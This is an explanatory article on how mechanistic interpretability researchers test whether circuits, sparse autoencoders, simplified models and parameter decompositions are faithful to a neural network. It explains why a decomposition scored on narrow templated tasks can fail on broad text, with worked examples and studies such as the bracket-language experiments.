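# Narrow tasks and broad data in testing whether a decomposition is faithful to a neural network

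## What does it mean to say that a decomposition is faithful?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. They usually divide the network into parts, study the parts, and use them to explain the whole. Such a division is called a decomposition. It is faithful to the extent that the network behaves as before when researchers keep only the parts included in the decomposition and remove the rest. They test this by running the network on a set of inputs, and the same decomposition can score well on one set and very badly on another.

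Most of these networks are language models, which take a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual design is the transformer, which turns each token of the text into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The model uses the final total to calculate a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities.

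All of this is arithmetic on millions or billions of weights, and nobody can read an algorithm off them. The network is already divided into neurons, heads and layers, but as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), these pieces don't always match single, interpretable computations. So researchers impose their own divisions by masking out connections, penalising the use of many parts at once, or training a simpler stand-in for a piece of the network. The result is an enforced decomposition, in which the method makes the parts separate whether or not the network is divided in the same places. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all of its machinery on every input. If it did, there would be no separable parts to find.

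### Four kinds of enforced decomposition

A **circuit** is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. The best-known one comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the pruned circuit keeps 26 of those 144 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, some turn attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers did not prune the MLPs.

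A **simplified model** keeps every component but coarsens the numbers that pass between them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. From 1,000 training sequences, they collected an attention head's queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines which earlier positions the head reads from. They calculated the few directions that account for most of these vectors (the leading singular vectors), then ran the network again with every query and key projected onto those directions, sometimes as few as four. The directions depend on the 1,000 sequences as well as on the network, so a different sample could give different ones.

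A **trained sparse substitute** replaces a piece of the network with something that a second round of training has produced. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations x at some point in the network (the vector of numbers there), rewrites them as a longer list h of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for these autoencoders, give the basic form:

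h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The W's and b's are weights that training adjusts, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The loss adds the error of the rebuilt vector x̂ to a term that grows with the total strength of the features, and λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. A transcoder has nearly the same shape, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace a computation, while the autoencoder only re-describes a state. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a feature in a GPT-2 small transcoder whose strongest direct triggers were fragments like "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko". The feature seems to respond to European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

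A **parameter decomposition** splits the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, each the product of one column of numbers and one row:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Training pushes this sum towards the original weights and limits how many pieces matter on any one input. A companion network predicts each piece's causal importance, from 0 (not needed on this input) to 1 (needed). Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. One piece they describe, from an attention matrix, is active on certain copula verbs, the family that includes "is" and "was".

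### What goes in the place of a missing part

To test any of these, researchers ablate the parts that the decomposition leaves out, meaning they run the network with those parts' contributions removed. Later layers still take each ablated part's output as an input, so researchers have to replace that output with some number, called the reference value.

Setting a component's output to zero is the obvious choice, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They suspected that later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, which zero removes. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input. For instance, to test a circuit on "The keys on the cabinet", researchers can replace the activations outside the circuit with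 those from "The key on the cabinet".

Mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the dataset and leaves whatever is constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names filled in, one template at a time. Such an average still carries the sentence's grammar but not which name appears twice, so the circuit only has to supply the name. Miller and colleagues found that changing choices like this one can shift a circuit's score considerably.

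The replacement input also helps define the task. Suppose it is the original sentence with one of the names swapped for a random one. According to *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the circuit then has to rank the correct name above a random name, which isn't the same as producing the correct name.

To test a sparse substitute, researchers splice its output into the running network, which then loses whatever the substitute failed to capture. With a parameter decomposition, they instead shrink or delete the pieces of low causal importance.

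### Scoring a circuit on its task

Once the ablated network runs, its behaviour needs a number. The standard one for circuits is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

G is the full network, treated as a graph of components and connections. C is the circuit, meaning the network with everything outside the circuit ablated. ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. m measures success at the task, averaged over the test prompts. It is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

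The denominator is the gain from the empty circuit to the full network, and f is the share of that gain which the circuit recovers. A score of 1 means that the circuit reaches the same average logit difference as the network, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, note that f can fall outside this range. It is below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty one, and above 1 when the circuit does better than the full network. The second case can arise because some heads work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name, and a circuit without them would score higher than the full network.

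Whether a score of 1.2 is good depends on the aim, and Mueller and colleagues separate two aims that the literature tends to treat as one. A high score is good if the aim is to find the components that help with a task. But if the aim is to learn what the network actually does, which is the aim that fits the word "faithful", an overshoot should count as an error, just as a shortfall does.

The logit difference also depends on only two tokens out of tens of thousands. A circuit could keep "Mary" exactly as far above "John" as the full network does, rank "banana" above both, and still get f = 1.

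### Scoring on any text at all

Ordinary text has no wrong name to compare against, so researchers need measures that work at any position in any text. KL divergence is one. Let p be the full network's distribution over next tokens and q the distribution after ablation. Then

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

with the sum running over every token t in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the distributions are identical, and otherwise positive. If the network gives two tokens 50% each and the circuit gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). It requires no correct answer, only the network's own prediction, which is why it suits every task, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, note.

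Researchers also use KL divergence to test circuits on narrow tasks. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the KL divergence between circuits and the original model on a task of continuing repeated sequences, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures it only at the last position of each prompt. The breadth of a test depends on its inputs, even when the measure could be applied to all text.

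The other common measure is added cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. A loss of 3.0 nats means that the model gave the true token a probability of about 1 in 20, as a geometric mean over the text. Dunefsky and colleagues describe measuring the added loss for a transcoder by running the original model on a large body of text, running it again on the same text with the transcoder in place of the MLP, and subtracting the first loss from the second. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists added losses for standard autoencoders in nine models, measured on 256 validation sequences per model. They range from 0.08 nats (GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B) to 0.24 (Pythia-6.9B).

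Added loss can be small even when KL divergence is large. A decomposition may raise the probability of the true token at some positions and lower it at others, and these errors can cancel in the average loss. They can't cancel in the average KL divergence because it is never negative at any position.

Many papers turn the added loss into a percentage, the loss recovered:

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

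Here H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, H* is the loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss with zeros in place. This is the formula for f with loss as the measure. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs the model three times on the same 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens, once unmodified, once with the activations at the chosen layer set to zero, and once with the reconstruction at that layer. An autoencoder that always outputs zeros would score 0% and a perfect one 100% (*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

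The percentage of loss recovered can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because the comparison is with zeroing the layer, which may ruin the model. If the loss is 3.0 for the original model and 8.0 with the layer zeroed, a reconstruction that raises the loss by 0.25 nats still recovers 95%.

A good score on any of these measures is also not enough by itself to show that a decomposition is faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for having found the network's real mechanisms. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictionary of unlimited size, with a single feature active on each input, which could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

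### Faithful on which inputs?

Every score so far is an average over a set of inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, defining the score as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both averages over a dataset D. The common notation for f omits the dataset, but the score still depends on it. The claim that a circuit is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs, much as a score of 0.8 is incomplete without the reference value.

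A narrow distribution is a set of inputs that researchers build from templates, or restrict to one task, prompt or domain. A broad distribution is a sample of the text the network originally learned from, or of a close substitute. Here is a typical templated prompt, from a task in which the model has to name a later year:

> The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17

And here is a made-up scrap of the kind of text one finds on the web:

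> Update: the bakery on Mill Road has reopened!! Hours are shorter for now (8 to 2, closed Mondays) and they've run out of the rye, but Dana says

In the prompt about the war, only the last position counts, and the model succeeds if it predicts a two-digit number above 41. The bakery post tests predictions at every position, so doing well requires information about punctuation, opening hours, when to close brackets, how local news is usually written, and, roughly, what a person called Dana might say about bread.

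A large dataset can still be narrow. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 sentences for the indirect-object task alone, and all of them require the model to solve the same problem. Held-out data from the same templates don't help much either. Arora and colleagues found their circuits for subject-verb agreement on 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested them on 40 new pairs. This guards against a circuit that works only for particular nouns and verbs, but it can't show what the circuit does with the bakery post. The researchers themselves call real-world data "nontemplatic and messy".

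For broad data, researchers mostly use public collections such as the Pile, a large and varied body of text for training language models, or OpenWebText, which consists of web pages. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, trains its autoencoders on 50 million tokens of the Pile and takes its test text from OpenWebText.

An invented example shows how far apart the two kinds of test can lie. Imagine a circuit for the indirect-object task, with these results:

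| Test | Full model | Everything ablated | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompts (logit difference, higher is better) | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 80% |
| General text (loss in nats, lower is better) | 3.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 10% |

On the task, f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, and most researchers would call the circuit fairly faithful. On general text, the full model's loss is 5.0 nats lower than the fully ablated model's, but the circuit's is only 0.5 nats lower, so f = 0.1. The full model gives the true next token a probability of about 1 in 20, compared with about 1 in 1,800 for the circuit and 1 in 3,000 for the fully ablated model.

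Both numbers are correct. The circuit contains most of what the network uses to choose between "Mary" and "John", but very little of what it uses to predict the text of a bakery post. Someone who knew only the 0.8 could not work out the 10% without running the circuit on general text. In the real indirect-object circuit, the heads that copy the name are among the parts with the clearest job on the task, yet Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that nobody had yet characterised what those heads do across the whole range of the model's data.

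## Why can a decomposition match a network on narrow data and fail elsewhere?

The invented circuit above recovered 80% of the score on its task but only 10% on general text. Such a gap can arise in at least four ways. The task may use only a small part of what each weight matrix can do. The effects of the parts that researchers removed may cancel out on the task but not elsewhere. A part may have functions that the task doesn't use. Finally, an average over one set of inputs puts almost no limit on the average over another. A single decomposition can have all four problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

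### Directions that the task never uses

A weight matrix multiplies the vector that arrives from earlier in the network. Take a very small one, written row by row:

W = [[2, 1], [0, 1]]

Suppose that every prompt in a task sends W a vector along (1, 0). The output is then W's first column, (2, 0), or a multiple of it, because the zero in the input wipes out the second column. Someone who studies only this task can put any numbers at all in the second column without changing the output. Here are two attempts next to the original:

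| Matrix | Output on (1, 0), the task | Output on (0, 1), never in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original: [[2, 1], [0, 1]] | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| First replacement: [[2, 0], [0, 0]] | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second replacement: [[2, −5], [0, 3]] | (2, 0) | (−5, 3) |

Both replacements are exact on the task. On (0, 1), the first outputs nothing and the second outputs something large and wrong.

The same trick works in any number of dimensions. Let x be any activation vector from the task, and let v be a vector at right angles to all of them. Then for any vector u,

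(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(vᵀx) = Wx

because vᵀx is zero. In the table, v is (0, 1), and u is (−1, −1) for the first replacement and (−6, 2) for the second. More prompts from the same task don't help, since a million vectors along (1, 0) leave u exactly as free as one does.

The inputs don't have to lie exactly on one line either. If a task prompt produces the input (1, 0.01), W gives (2.01, 0.01) and the second replacement gives (1.95, 0.03). Most researchers would accept that as close, but the replacement's error on (0, 1) is 100 times larger.

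The method determines what ends up in the unused directions. Friedman and colleagues projected queries and keys onto a few directions, which sets the components in all other directions to zero, as in the first replacement. A method that trains new weights from a random start can leave almost any values there, as in the second replacement.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) make this argument about parameter decomposition in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their main test case uses two prompts of three tokens each, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually continue with "np" and "pd". One of the models they decomposed passes vectors of 768 numbers between its layers. Both prompts begin with the same token, and the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the two prompts produce at most five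 different vectors at any point in the network. To match the network on these prompts, a matrix that takes those vectors as input needs to be right in five directions at most, and it can do anything in the other 763.

Parameter decomposition normally requires the pieces to add up to the original weights, and one might expect this to settle the matter. It doesn't, as the small matrix shows:

[[2, −5], [0, 3]] + [[0, 6], [0, −2]] = [[2, 1], [0, 1]]

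The pieces sum to exactly W. But the second piece outputs zero on every task input, so a method that looks for unneeded pieces will mark it as unneeded and treat the first piece, with its meaningless −5 and 3, as the mechanism for the task.

Vigouroux and Sharkey show something similar in a toy network that squeezes five inputs into two numbers and expands them again. A decomposition trained on all five inputs finds one piece per input in the squeezing matrix. When they ran the same method with only input 2 active, the piece it found had the right weights for input 2 but arbitrary weights for the other four inputs, because those inputs were always zero. The method also produced many unused pieces, with non-zero weights for every input except input 2.

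Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated the comparison on a 12-layer transformer trained on the Pile, with 85 million weights outside its embeddings. A decomposition trained only on the two Python prompts reproduced the model's answers to both. They then removed its pieces one at a time and measured the KL divergence on more than 100,000 tokens of general Pile text, leaving out any sequence that contained the prompts. Removing any of the pieces did heavy damage, because it also subtracted the arbitrary values the piece had in directions that the prompts don't use but general text does. The damage figure is the 99th percentile over tokens, so the effect on a typical token may be milder. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, adds general text to the training to constrain the pieces in these directions.

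### Removed parts that cancel out

Researchers usually judge the parts outside a circuit as a group. They ablate all of them at once, and if the output barely changes, they conclude that none of them mattered. Suppose that the group contains two heads, X and Y, which add these amounts to the logit of the right answer:

| Inputs | Head X | Head Y | Change if both go | Change if only X goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
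| Task prompts | +3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Other text | +3 | +1 | −4 | −3 |

Ablating the two heads together has no noticeable effect on the task, although each head moves the logit by 3. On other text, the same ablation lowers the logit by 4.

A pruning method can find exact cancellations even if they are rare, because it tries out combinations of parts and keeps whichever ones score well on the task. Even 20 candidate parts have more than a million subsets. Some of those will cancel by luck, and the search is more likely to keep them.

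Such a search can even find a circuit for a nonsense task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and pruned them to isolate the parts responsible for hand-crafted tasks. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reproduced most of the main results on small models trained on simple stories. The author then invented a task in which a prompt like "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version, with "she" and "he". A model trained on stories has no reason to contain a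 mechanism for the nonsense version, so the selection of which parts to remove probably created that behaviour.

A developer of parameter decomposition replied under the post that their team had run into similar trouble. The developer argued that if researchers zero- or mean-ablate enough nodes in a large graph, they can get almost any result from very few remaining nodes, because they can choose to ablate important nodes whose effects cancel in just the right way. The developer traced the worry to an appendix of the first paper on the method, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025).

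As a remedy, it proposes ablating only the subset of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal does the most damage, rather than the whole group. An optimiser, which the developers call an adversary, searches for that subset. In the table above, the adversary would remove only head X, and the task logit would fall by 3. Researchers can therefore catch this kind of cancellation with the task prompts alone. But no experiment on the task's own activations can reveal unused directions.

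Bushnaq and colleagues ran this test on their small language model, which gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They first pruned the model's pieces in the ordinary way to find those responsible for this prediction, which left a circuit of six. Some carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and others respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the six pieces give "her" a probability of 0.895. When the adversary chose which of the other pieces to ablate, the probability dropped below 0.0005.

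They explain that the six pieces are enough to produce "her", but can't suppress the network's other pathways, which lead to different words. This doesn't matter when every other piece is removed, because those pathways are gone too. But when only some are removed, the pieces that make a rival word more likely may remain without the pieces that normally suppress it. A second search, with the adversary on throughout, kept 150 pieces instead of six, and these kept the probability of "her" at 0.443 under attack. That is still well below 0.586, and the researchers accept that their larger graph is incomplete.

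The small circuit in this case did better than the full model, 0.895 against 0.586, and Bushnaq and colleagues often saw this in circuits that they pruned without an adversary. An unexpectedly good score may therefore be a reason to distrust a circuit. The same six pieces also predicted "her" after "The lady lost", so a researcher who checked a slightly reworded prompt would have been reassured.

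In their linkpost on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers wrote that these results cast "some doubt" on the subnetworks that most other methods find, since most of those methods use no adversary. That seems a fair reason for suspicion, though they didn't rerun the other methods' published circuits to see which would fail. The adversarial test can also fail a good circuit, because an adversary with enough freedom can break it by accumulating random noise from parts that hardly matter. The developers limit this by making the adversary choose one ablation pattern for a whole batch of inputs, but they say they don't know how much robustness to demand.

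*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that zero and mean ablation push the network into unusual states, so a pruned circuit may reflect how the remaining parts compensate rather than how the network normally works. It recommends resample ablation instead, which takes replacement values from a corrupted prompt, such as one with the gender of the pronouns reversed. These values are more realistic, but the original and corrupted prompts belong to the same task, so researchers who used only such pairs would still miss the loss of 4 on other text.

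### Parts with more than one job

So far, each part has had a fixed job that the test either measured or missed. In real networks, a part's job can look different on different kinds of text.

One reason is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them along overlapping directions, which works as long as only a few are present at once. The toy network that compresses five inputs into two numbers has to do this. If its five directions were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would be 72 degrees apart, and a part that reads along one direction would respond to each neighbour at 31% strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). A researcher who tested the part only on inputs containing that direction's feature would describe it as a clean detector for that feature. General text also contains the neighbouring features, so the part would respond to those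 too, and the description would be wrong.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that one of the princess circuit's six pieces, in the first layer's MLP, is active on female names and words about women, which fits its apparent role. But it is also active in a range of unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones in particular. In some other decompositions, they saw signs of single pieces doing two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming vector pointed strongly along the piece's input direction or strongly against it. A task that produced only the first kind of vector would reveal only one of the two jobs.

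Researchers can't read a component's function off the weights either. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research, two components can have a large effective connection in the weights and still never interact on real data. Such connections are a by-product of passing many features through a narrow channel, and they suggest a function the components don't have. So researchers need data to tell which connections matter, and the data must include the cases where they do.

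The best-known example of a part that researchers had to redescribe is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7). It is one of the heads that work against the correct name in the indirect-object task, so it looks like a defect on that task alone. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, October 2023) studied it on OpenWebText.

They found that head 10.7 corrects a common mistake. Earlier layers often predict that a word already in the text will come next. The head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, the word that earlier heads copy happens to be the right answer, so lowering its logit hurts performance, but across general text the head lowers the model's loss.

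To check this, the researchers first sampled from the 5% of completions on which the head had the largest effect, and found that 80% of the sample fitted the description. Then they stripped the head down. They kept its response only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of the response that lowers the logit of the token itself. Everything else they ablated. They compared the resulting KL divergence, averaged over OpenWebText, with the divergence after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect on the output:

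effect explained = 1 − D(stripped head) / D(ablated head) = 76.9%

If removing the head's direct effect shifts the model's predictions by 1 unit, keeping only copy suppression shifts them by 0.231. This figure leaves out the head's effects through later layers, although most of its effect on the loss is direct. The researchers also did not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly. In 2023, they believed that nobody had described a single component of a language model more completely. The case is still instructive three years later, but it covers only one head in a very small, old model.

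Head 10.7 turned out to have one main job rather than several. Other researchers had described "anti-copying" heads, which work against the continuation of a repeated sequence. McDougall and colleagues found that, of all the heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 did this most strongly on random repeated tokens and also had the highest score for suppressing names. Researchers had given two narrow labels to a single broad behaviour. The practical danger is the same as with a part that has two jobs. Anyone who pruned the model for the name task could drop the head, see the logit difference go up, and lose something the model needs on ordinary text.

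The study also shows that the contributions of real heads depend on each other, unlike those of heads X and Y. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main heads that copy the correct name, later heads made up for some of the loss. Head 10.7 and a similar head in the last layer accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less copying to suppress and so pushed the correct name down less. A researcher who judged the copying heads by how far the logit difference fell would have underestimated their contribution.

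Some researchers now try to describe parts on the whole training distribution from the start. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports an automated pipeline in which a language model writes a short account of when a single weight matters, then checks the account on held-out data. The pipeline found accounts that passed for 17–35% of the non-zero weights in two weight-sparse models, and for 5–9% in two ordinary models. This is progress, but even in the sparse models the pipeline found no passing account for most non-zero weights, perhaps because no short account exists or perhaps because the pipeline missed it.

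### What an average leaves open

The last cause is only arithmetic, and it applies to any decomposition. Suppose that a task makes up a share p of some broad collection of text. Let L be the average KL divergence between the network and the decomposition. Then

L_broad = p · L_task + (1 − p) · L_rest

A perfect score on the task means L_task = 0, so the equation becomes L_broad = (1 − p) · L_rest. L_rest can be arbitrarily large, so L_broad can be too. If the task is a thousandth of the data and the decomposition is off by 5 nats everywhere else, the broad average is 4.995 nats, which is 0.005 lower than if the decomposition were also off by 5 nats on the task.

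In the other direction there is a limit, but usually a feeble one. KL divergence is never negative, so L_rest is at least zero, and therefore

L_task ≤ L_broad / p

Here is what an excellent broad score of 0.05 nats guarantees about tasks of different sizes:

| Share of the broad data (p) | Largest possible error on the task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.5 nats |
| 0.01 | 5 nats |
| 0.001 | 50 nats |

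The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. A substitute that ignored the text and gave every token the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8 nats, so a guarantee that the error is at most 50 nats is useless. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 nats on a task with p = 0.001 would require a broad average below 0.0001 nats.

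An error of 50 nats is unlikely in practice, but a broad average can also hide much smaller errors. If a decomposition fails the task completely, with an error of 8 nats there, and averages 0.042 nats on everything else, its broad score is 0.001 × 8 + 0.999 × 0.042 ≈ 0.050. Completely repairing the task would lower the score to 0.042. Few people would guess from those two scores that one decomposition could do the task and the other couldn't. Training to minimise the broad average has the same problem, because getting a rare task right lowers that average very little.

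Added cross-entropy loss doesn't give even this feeble limit, because gains on other text can offset a failure on the task.

A real part of a network can have much more effect on some data than on the rest, as head 10.7 does. Half of the head's total benefit to the loss came from the 5% of completions from which McDougall and colleagues drew their sample. Per completion, the head therefore helped about 19 times as much there as in the remaining 95%. An average over all of OpenWebText does not show this difference.

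The equation also holds within a single task. If one in 50 prompts in a templated dataset depends on a different mechanism, a circuit can fail on all of these prompts and still agree with the network on 98% of the dataset.

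## What happens when a simplified or pruned network meets inputs it was not fitted to?

Researchers can test for this kind of failure directly by fitting a simplified or pruned version of a network on one set of inputs and comparing it with the original on another. Friedman and colleagues did this in 2023 with small transformers and strings of brackets, and presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. Their models are tiny by today's standards, but brackets have an advantage over ordinary text because each string's structure is known, so the researchers could say exactly how each test set differed from the training set.

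### Familiar and unfamiliar brackets

The language has 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Brackets have to close in the reverse of the order they opened, so "([])" is legal and "([)]" isn't. The depth at any position is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be a long way back.

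The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on 200,000 strings. Each layer has one attention head, and the model passes 32-dimensional vectors between layers. As far as the researchers could tell, the model solves the task in two steps. The first layer computes the depth at each position. A head can do this by attending equally to every position so far and counting +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, which gives depth / t at position t. The head in the second layer then uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. The researchers simplified only this second head.

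They made several test sets of 20,000 strings each and scored the model on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their partners:

| Test set | What is new about the strings | Original model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | Only the bracket types, as when "([])" was in training and "{()}" is in the test | Perfect |
| Unseen structure | The pattern of opening and closing | Nearly perfect |
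| Unseen depth | Nesting beyond the training limit of 10 | About 75% |

Two of the simplifications depend on data. One, described earlier, uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to project onto a few leading directions. The other, clustering, sorts the keys and queries from the same 1,000 training strings into groups, then replaces each new key or query with the centre of the nearest group. A third simplification, one-hot attention, uses no data and gives all of the head's attention to the position with the highest score.

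The researchers then compared each simplified model with the original in two ways. One was the share of final predictions on which the models agreed. The other compared where the second head looks. Call the original attention pattern P, the simplified one Q, and their average M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

where D is the KL divergence. Ordinary KL divergence from P to Q becomes infinite if Q gives zero weight to a position that P uses, and one-hot attention gives zero to every position except one. Comparing both patterns with their average avoids this and keeps the result between 0 and ln 2, or about 0.69.

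The simplified model kept only four of the 32 dimensions and still matched the original on nearly 100% of predictions for seen structures. On unseen structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed from it considerably. Clustering produced a similar gap. Judging the network by its four-dimensional version would have led someone to conclude wrongly that it couldn't handle new structures.

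The words "seen" and "unseen" make the test sound more exotic than it was. The number of ways to arrange n pairs of brackets is the Catalan number

(2n)! / (n! (n + 1)!)

Fifteen pairs of brackets can form about 9.7 million balanced structures, or slightly fewer with the limit on depth. A long string therefore almost never repeats a structure from training, and the longest string in the seen-structure set has only 30 tokens. To separate the effect of length from that of novelty, Friedman and colleagues divided the unseen structures into strings of up to 32 tokens and longer ones. The simplified models did worse on both groups than on seen structures.

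They also drew a new sample the same way they drew the training strings. Almost all of its structures were new, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with unseen structures. So the simplification looked almost perfect only on the unusual set, and it broke down on ordinary new strings from the training distribution.

### What the simplified models missed

When the simplified model attends to the wrong position, it is usually off by an even number of places. This is because every bracket changes the depth by exactly one, so the depth is even after an even number of tokens and odd after an odd number. The simplified model keeps this odd-or-even distinction, which stands out in the head's keys and queries, but loses some of the finer difference between, say, depth 4 and depth 6. A short string with a familiar structure probably has few positions it could confuse in this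 way, so the simplified model works well enough there.

On strings with deeper nesting, a version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Plots of the keys and queries showed the new depths roughly where expected, but crowded together. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the model may use extra directions to tell the deeper levels apart. Strings of depth 10 or less would hardly vary along those directions, so a projection fitted to those strings would discard the directions. If so, this is an example in a trained network of the problem of unused directions from the previous section.

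The researchers accept that more varied data might repair some of this, but they didn't try it. They also say it might not be enough, because SVD ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, which can differ from how much the predictions depend on them. Suppose one direction accounts for 1% of the variation but is the only one that separates depth 4 from depth 6. A four-dimensional version would drop it even if every possible depth were in the sample.

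One-hot attention, by contrast, was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper strings, though it matched the original closely on seen and unseen structures. As a hypothetical example, suppose the original head gives 0.40 of its attention to the correct bracket, which is round, and 0.35 and 0.25 to two square brackets. The square brackets get 0.60 of the attention in total, so the model may predict a square one. One-hot attention gives everything to the round bracket, so the model gets the answer right. This explanation fits the results, since one-hot attention helped most at great depths and where the original already attended most to the correct position.

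Someone who relied on the one-hot version would therefore expect the network to handle deep nesting better than it does. This simplification did well on new structures but failed on new depths, so passing one test of generalisation doesn't guarantee passing another.

### Real code in other languages

The bracket task is artificial, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on computer code. They trained four-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer to predict the next character in about 202,000 Java functions, none with brackets nested more than three deep. They tested the models on new Java functions, on Java with deeper nesting, and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. This time they simplified one head at a time by projecting its keys and queries, and counted how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly.

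Agreement was higher on Java than on the other languages, and the difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.005) however many dimensions the researchers kept. But there was no visible gap on Java with deeper nesting. They guess that in code written by people, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so the model depends less on any one head's exact depth calculation.

The size of the gap also depended on what the model was predicting. It was small for whitespace and reserved words like "return", perhaps because a few nearby characters are enough to predict them, and larger for closing brackets and repeated names. In the worst case, with 16 of 64 dimensions kept, simplifying a single head cut agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for an unseen language. That head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current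 text and copies whatever came next. To copy correctly, the head must pick out one exact position, which is harder when simplification makes the keys less distinct.

These figures are for an outlier, and 75% would already have worried a careful researcher before any test on Go or PHP. The gap also did not appear in every test. In a further experiment on a small artificial language of commands, Friedman and colleagues found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small but consistent one when the sequences were longer than in training. However, they simplified only one component at a time, and they point out that an explanation of a whole circuit would usually simplify many, in which case the errors might add up.

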